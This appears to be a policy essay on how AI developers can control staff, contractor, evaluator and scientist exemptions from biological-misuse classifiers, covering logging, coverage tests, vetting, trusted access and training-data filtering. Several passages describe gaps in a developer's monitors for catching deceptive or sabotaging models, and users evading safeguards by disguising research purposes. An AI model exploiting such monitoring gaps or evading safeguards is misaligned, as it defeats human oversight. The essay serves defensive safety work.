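Reporting duties help even less. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which generally must involve actual injury, or deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI law researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks even the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified under SB 53, the RAISE Act or a newer Illinois law, SB 315. On the same reading, a company could leave its biological classifiers off for eleven months without having to report it, as long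 as nobody was injured.

The Illinois law may help more than its wording suggests. From January 2028, it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are good. Anthropic's contractor gap was a failure to carry out a fairly good plan, and an auditor who asked for a list of everyone exempt from the classifiers might have discovered that tens of thousands of names were missing. Transformer presents the lack of a check on the plans' quality as a weakness, which it is for a company with a poor plan.

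## How access for staff and testers can be controlled

An auditor can check who is exempt from the classifiers only if the developer keeps a list. The list is more useful if each entry also records why the person needs the exemption, who approved it and when it ends.

A developer might hire a virologist to test whether its new model is better than the last one at troubleshooting laboratory work. Like the organisers of a trial with harmless tasks, she needs the blocking classifiers turned off but can probably work with a model that still has its refusal training.

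### The life of one exemption

Her exemption could go through eight steps. Developers have disclosed some of these steps, though often for a different group of people or a different asset.

| Step | What it prevents | Main cost | What developers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a stated purpose | Access that comes automatically with a job or platform | A few minutes per request | OpenAI considers intended use when scientists apply for special access |
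| Vetting | Access for people with a known history that should rule them out | Delay and loss of privacy | Anthropic vets organisations that want exemptions |
| Approval by a second person | People granting access to themselves or their friends | The second person's time | Anthropic requires it for model weights; for unfiltered use it is a proposal |
| Limits on model, topic and time | Use of the exemption for other work | More settings to maintain | Anthropic limits exemptions to certain classifier actions; fixed time limits are a proposal |
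| Restricted environment | Copied keys, shared logins and bulk copying of answers | Slower, less convenient work | OpenAI and Anthropic have both used one in past biology tests |
| Logging | Misuse that leaves no trace | A store of dangerous text to protect | Anthropic monitors exempt customers and part of its internal use |
| Review | Logs that nobody reads | Skilled staff time | Anthropic reviews internal use, mainly for misbehaviour by models |
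| Expiry | Old accounts and keys that still work | Interruptions when a project overruns | Anthropic can withdraw an exemption; automatic expiry is a proposal |

Developers have disclosed much more about how they restrict customers and protect model weights than about how they control staff use of unfiltered models. OpenAI, for example, had an insider-risk programme in 2025 but listed it among its measures for protecting the weights.

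A stated purpose is most useful after the developer has granted access. If the virologist writes only "biology testing" in her request, any question she asks will fit it. A reviewer can notice when she starts asking about something else if she wrote that she would compare two models on problems in growing harmless viruses. The purpose also determines which kind of unfiltered access she needs, or whether a stored set of answers would be enough.

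Having a second person approve each exemption takes little time when few people need one. If each request takes ten minutes, 200 testers would take up about 33 hours. At the same rate, 50,000 contractors would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. An approver with that many requests would probably stop reading them. But a queue that long would also have been useful, because someone would have had to ask why 50,000 people needed the exemption.

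How narrowly a developer can limit a grant of access depends partly on engineering. Restricting it to one model is straightforward if each login works only with the model under test. Restricting it by topic is harder, because if a classifier produces a single score for help with biological weapons, the developer can't stop blocking virology and keep blocking toxicology without separate scores or a second classifier. Anthropic described its exemptions in 2025 as "targeted" and reserved the right to restore blocking if a customer went outside the agreed scope, which implies that it can set such limits for at least some customers.

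Time limits mainly protect against stolen logins and testers who later decide to misuse their access. Suppose 50 testers each need access for ten days a year. Permanent access would give an attacker 18,250 person-days a year in which to steal a working login or put pressure on a tester. Automatic expiry after the ten days would reduce this to 500. Expiry does little against someone who took the job to ask the model one question, because they can ask it on the first day.

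In a restricted environment, the tester uses a managed computer or a supervised room and never handles an API key. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study worked this way with the research-only GPT-4. This setup makes it harder to share access or collect thousands of replies, though testers can still remember answers. The main drawback is that it doesn't suit large automated tests, which need to send thousands of questions by program. For those, the developer could issue a key that works only from particular machines and only for the length of the test.

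### Recording what the classifiers would have blocked

A developer can set blocking and logging separately, so the safest design checks for exemptions last. The classifier scores every exchange, the system records every score above the threshold, and the software then checks whether the user is exempt from blocking. If someone grants an exemption by mistake, the user gets replies that the system should have blocked, but the system still sends alerts. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag turned off both blocking and logging.

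Anthropic's newest classifiers add only roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model. When the verdict doesn't affect the response, the system can compute it later, so the tester notices no difference.

The alerts should go to people outside the tester's own team. A red-team leader expects alarming questions and may trust the person asking them, or may be the one misusing the model. But outside reviewers don't know what is normal for a red-teamer. Someone who sends 50 harmful prompts a day for work may set off nearly 50 alerts.

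Reviewers therefore need to see the stated purpose next to each alert. A red-teamer looking for jailbreaks has usually finished once the model gives a harmful answer. Someone who goes on to ask why a particular step keeps failing is probably no longer testing the safeguards. No developer is publicly known to review its biology testers this way, so this part of the design is a proposal.

Nobody can read everything. If reviewers open a random share $s$ of a tester's flagged conversations, and $k$ of those conversations are real misuse, the chance that they open at least one is

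$$P(\text{at least one opened}) = 1-(1-s)^k$$

With $s$ at 10% and five such conversations, the chance is 41%. Raising $s$ to 30% increases it to 83%. For a tester who needs only one conversation, the chances are 10% and 30%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the misuse. Random review is therefore a much better defence against long projects than against a single question.

Anthropic monitors its staff's AI use, but it built the system to catch misbehaving models, and the system leaves large gaps for monitoring staff. According to the August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, two Claude models check exchanges after the fact, concentrating on AI agents that use tools, such as those that write and run code. One checks all the relevant output from the most common agent software. The other also reads the prompts, but only for a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might do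 something with serious effects. The system also samples 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently.

A staff member who asks about a pathogen in an ordinary chat would probably fall into the last group. At a rate of 0.02%, the chance that at least one exchange in a conversation of 20 is checked is about 0.4%. The monitors look for deception, sabotage and weakened security, so they might not flag a person's biology question. Anthropic logs most of the traffic it leaves unmonitored, so investigators could search it later if they had a reason to.

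A second stage filters the monitors' alerts, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. He objects particularly to excluding steps that involve no tools, because monitoring should never leave areas that are known to be unmonitored. This objection is even stronger for human misuse of biology, where all the harm may be in the text of a reply.

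Anthropic also has a broader plan, called "eyes on everything", to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. The company intends to complete this by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research.

Logs also create a risk, because a full record of a helpful-only model's answers about weapons would be worth stealing. A developer could store the scores separately from the replies, require two people to open a reply, and delete old replies. But deletion limits what later investigations can find. If Anthropic had kept its contractors' conversations for only 30 days, it could have searched conversations from less than a tenth of the eleven-month gap.

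### Checking that every route is screened

A coverage check tests whether the classifiers are running on every route to the model. The developer sends a harmless message that the classifiers are certain to flag through each route, including the public app, the API, cloud partners, contractor platforms and internal tools. On an ordinary route, the message should trigger a block and an alert. On an exempt route, it should get through but still trigger the alert. If either result is wrong, someone investigates.

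Antivirus companies have used the same idea since the 1990s. Their programs deliberately treat a short harmless file, the EICAR test file, as a virus so that anyone can confirm the program is on. As far as is publicly known, no AI developer runs such a check on its biological classifiers, so this is a proposal. It would cost almost nothing, and a daily check would have found Anthropic's gap within a day of it opening if the list of routes had included the contractor platforms.

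These routes might not have been tested, since Anthropic's February report had overlooked them. The developer therefore also needs to compare the number of exchanges processed by the servers that run the model with the number scored by the classifiers. The two totals should match on every route, exempt or not. Based on The Next Web's figure of 133 million exchanges in eleven months, Anthropic's totals would have differed by about 400,000 a day.

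A developer might hope to get the same assurance from ordinary alerts, since a route that never produces one looks suspicious. This works only for busy routes. If $n$ exchanges pass through a route and the classifier flags a share $q$ of them independently, the chance of seeing no alerts is approximately

$$P(\text{no alerts}) = e^{-nq}$$

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a platform with 20,000 exchanges a day would produce ten alerts a day on average, and a day with no alerts would happen about once in 22,000 days. A small team with 100 exchanges a day would have no alerts in 22% of months even with the classifier working, so small teams can detect a missing classifier only by running a deliberate test.

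A classifier could pass the test by recognising the familiar test message and still miss everything else, so the developer should vary the wording and test accuracy separately. The test should also check that alerts reach the people who would normally handle them. If it ends when the software writes a log entry, it would miss a broken connection between the log and the reviewers.

### What laboratory vetting can and can't teach

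Vetting could follow an existing model, the US Select Agent Program's background checks for laboratory staff. In these checks, called security risk assessments, the FBI checks the person's identity and fingerprints against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law disqualifies, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, and people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. An approval lasts at most three years.

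For the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called Tier 1 agents, the laboratory also reviews a person's suitability before and after giving them access. Staff have to know how to report worrying behaviour, including their own. The databases cover what someone has already done, while a suitability review might pick up a grievance or a crisis that has not led to a crime.

The programme also lets people without approval, such as cleaners and repair workers, enter a restricted area if an approved person escorts them the whole time. Uplift trials could borrow this rule, since they need many novices and can't investigate each one as thoroughly as they would a permanent member of staff. Organisers could fully vet a few supervisors and have them watch the participants.

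The analogy with laboratories fails in several ways. An AI company can't order an FBI check on its contractors, and many of them may live in countries whose records no American agency can search. Suitability reviews depend on colleagues who see each other every day, but a contractor may work alone at home and never meet anyone from the company. A laboratory can lock its freezers when someone leaves, whereas a developer can't take back an answer that a former tester has read.

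A developer can monitor testers more closely than a laboratory can monitor its scientists, because software can record every question a tester asks. If the logging works, the developer can rely less on predicting who will turn malicious and more on noticing what people do.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that vetting laboratory staff may not reliably predict malicious intent, raises privacy concerns, and can miss visitors, outside collaborators and hackers who target an insider. These points apply at least as well to vetting people who test AI models.

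A sensible proposal for most testers would probably be a lighter check than the Select Agent Program requires. An identity check, references, a criminal record check where the law allows one, and a conversation about their stated purpose would exclude the most obviously unsuitable people. For the few people who can use a helpful-only version of the strongest model for months, a proposal closer to a Tier 1 review is easier to justify.

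### Contractors and outside evaluators

Employees are the easiest group to control, because the developer hires them, pays them and runs their computers. A vendor does much of this for contractors, and the developer may not know their names. The simplest control is to leave the classifiers on for contractors, which would interrupt few conversations and cost much less than properly vetting tens of thousands of people.

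The few contractors whose tasks require an exemption could go through the same steps as employees. The developer could vet them itself, or set a minimum standard and audit the vendor against it. Each person should have their own login. An API key that worked only for named people and models would have been less useful to the contractors in the Mythos Preview incident.

Access is harder to control for red-teaming contractors, because their job gives them a reason to ask for dangerous information. A developer could hide most of each reply and show only a score for how harmful it was. The contractor could still find a jailbreak but would learn much less from it. However, reading replies helps people improve their attacks, and a real attacker could read them, so the test would somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work. The developer could reduce this problem by showing the full replies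 to a small vetted group.

Outside evaluators are usually few and well known. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The first two are government bodies and can use official security vetting for their staff, while METR is a private non-profit and has to make its own arrangements.

Evaluators have good reasons to resist monitoring by the developer. If the developer keeps their questions, it could train its next model to do well on them, even by accident, as happened when Anthropic failed to keep research transcripts out of its training data. Evaluators might also hesitate to ask awkward questions if the developer's staff were reading them.

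The evaluating organisation could instead keep the full logs and have someone outside the test team review them. The developer would receive only the number of exchanges and the number of classifier alerts, which would be enough to confirm that the classifiers were scoring and that use roughly matched the agreed plan. If something looked wrong, the two organisations could open the relevant conversations together.

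Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has already introduced a commercial product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. A similar system could suit evaluators, but keeping less data makes it harder to reconstruct a case later. Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing their own logs.

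A developer could adapt the practices that Anthropic now asks of its outside cyber testers for use in biology, requiring named users, separate logins and an end date for access. Even in a week-long test, none of these would take much time, especially if the developer vetted its regular evaluators in advance.

### Trusted access for scientists

Scientists outside the company can also get exemptions for research that the public filters would block. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still classed access based on a user's identity and context as an experimental or proposed safeguard. Anthropic was already granting exemptions to some customers by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI now both have programmes for life scientists.

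Eligibility depends mostly on the applicant's institution. Anthropic and OpenAI both check an organisation's security before relaxing their filters for it, and OpenAI also considers the intended use. These checks are reasonable, but a university or drug company may have thousands of employees, and once approved, it decides who gets a login, much as Anthropic's vendors decided who became a contractor. Requiring a list of named users would reduce this problem.

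The programmes offer different things, from Anthropic's separate version for life scientists to OpenAI's more detailed answers on dual-use topics. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was developing rules to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for work such as diagnostics and medical countermeasures. This might mean helpful-only models, but OpenAI didn't define the phrase.

An access programme can lift some restrictions and keep others. A vaccine designer might need detailed answers about how a virus escapes immunity but have no use for advice on spreading it. If the developer keeps a narrow classifier for requests about spreading viruses, even a malicious user with perfect credentials would face some obstacle. The narrow classifier would also raise fewer false alarms than the public one.

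Anthropic continues to monitor its exempt customers. In 2025, OpenAI ran monitors across every product that included its most advanced models, so the monitors presumably covered approved institutions too, even if the blocking rules differed.

Credentials are weak evidence of good intentions, particularly for novel weapons, where the attackers Anthropic worries about have doctorates and funding. The people in the five biology cases in its September 2026 threat report were working scientists, so they would probably have passed a check that only confirmed they were real biologists. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic warned that legitimate uses could give a malicious actor "plausible deniability".

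Checking the institution and the project might have worked better. In the case of the mosquito-borne virus, a developer that contacted the institution or asked for its biosafety committee's approval might have discovered the project's military link. Such checks burden honest applicants, especially small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries, who may have no compliance office to answer the developer's questions.

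### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Every control described so far applies to a model that already has dangerous knowledge. Developers can also try to keep that knowledge out of every version, including the helpful-only one, by searching the training data for documents that would help with weapons and removing them before training.

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and university researchers. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter worked in stages, like the classifier cascades described earlier. A list of suspicious terms picked out documents with little computation, and in some versions a small classifier then judged which of those to remove. Filtering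 added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

On two tests of hazardous biological knowledge, the average score fell from about 40% to about 30% with the strictest filter. Guessing would give about 25%. General ability hardly changed, with the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, going from about 45% to 43%.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models withstood when researchers had instead tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This difference matters if a model is stolen, because people can often reverse such "unlearning" with modest effort, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

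Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures the drop relative to the 25% that guessing would achieve:

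$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0-0.25} = \frac{0.337-0.308}{0.337-0.25} \approx 0.33$$

Here $a_0$ is the accuracy without filtering and $a_1$ is the accuracy with it. The same formula gives about two-thirds for *Deep Ignorance*. The two projects used different tests and filtered for different weapons, so the comparison doesn't show that one filter was better. Anthropic found no significant loss on the useful abilities it tested, such as science and coding.

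Both results come from models that knew little about weapons even without filtering. Unfiltered, they scored 34% and 40% on multiple-choice questions, and they were far less capable than the 2026 models that Anthropic thinks could help well-resourced attackers. A stronger model may be able to use the harmless science that remains to work out what the filter removed, which is one of the limits the Frontier Model Forum lists. For novel weapons, the danger also comes more from the model's scientific judgement than from its memory of particular documents.

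*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. An insider with a helpful-only model could paste in a scientific paper and ask for help with it, and many current models can search for the paper themselves. Filtering is therefore a better defence against novices who don't know what to look for than against experts who do.

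Filtering the training data also makes some research harder. A filtered model may write poor examples for training classifiers, and it would be less useful to vetted scientists. The developer can switch off a classifier for one approved laboratory in seconds, but it can't restore missing knowledge for that laboratory without retraining the model or supplying the documents. A trusted-access programme therefore has less to offer as the filter removes more dual-use virology.

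A developer could train two models, a filtered one for the public and most staff and contractors, and an unfiltered one for a small group of testers and scientists. Training the largest models twice would be very expensive. A cheaper option would be to filter only the narrowest and most dangerous material, such as detailed accounts of weaponisation, which few legitimate researchers need. The developer has to choose before training starts. If it later finds that the filter missed something, it can add a classifier within weeks but can't easily remove the knowledge from the weights.
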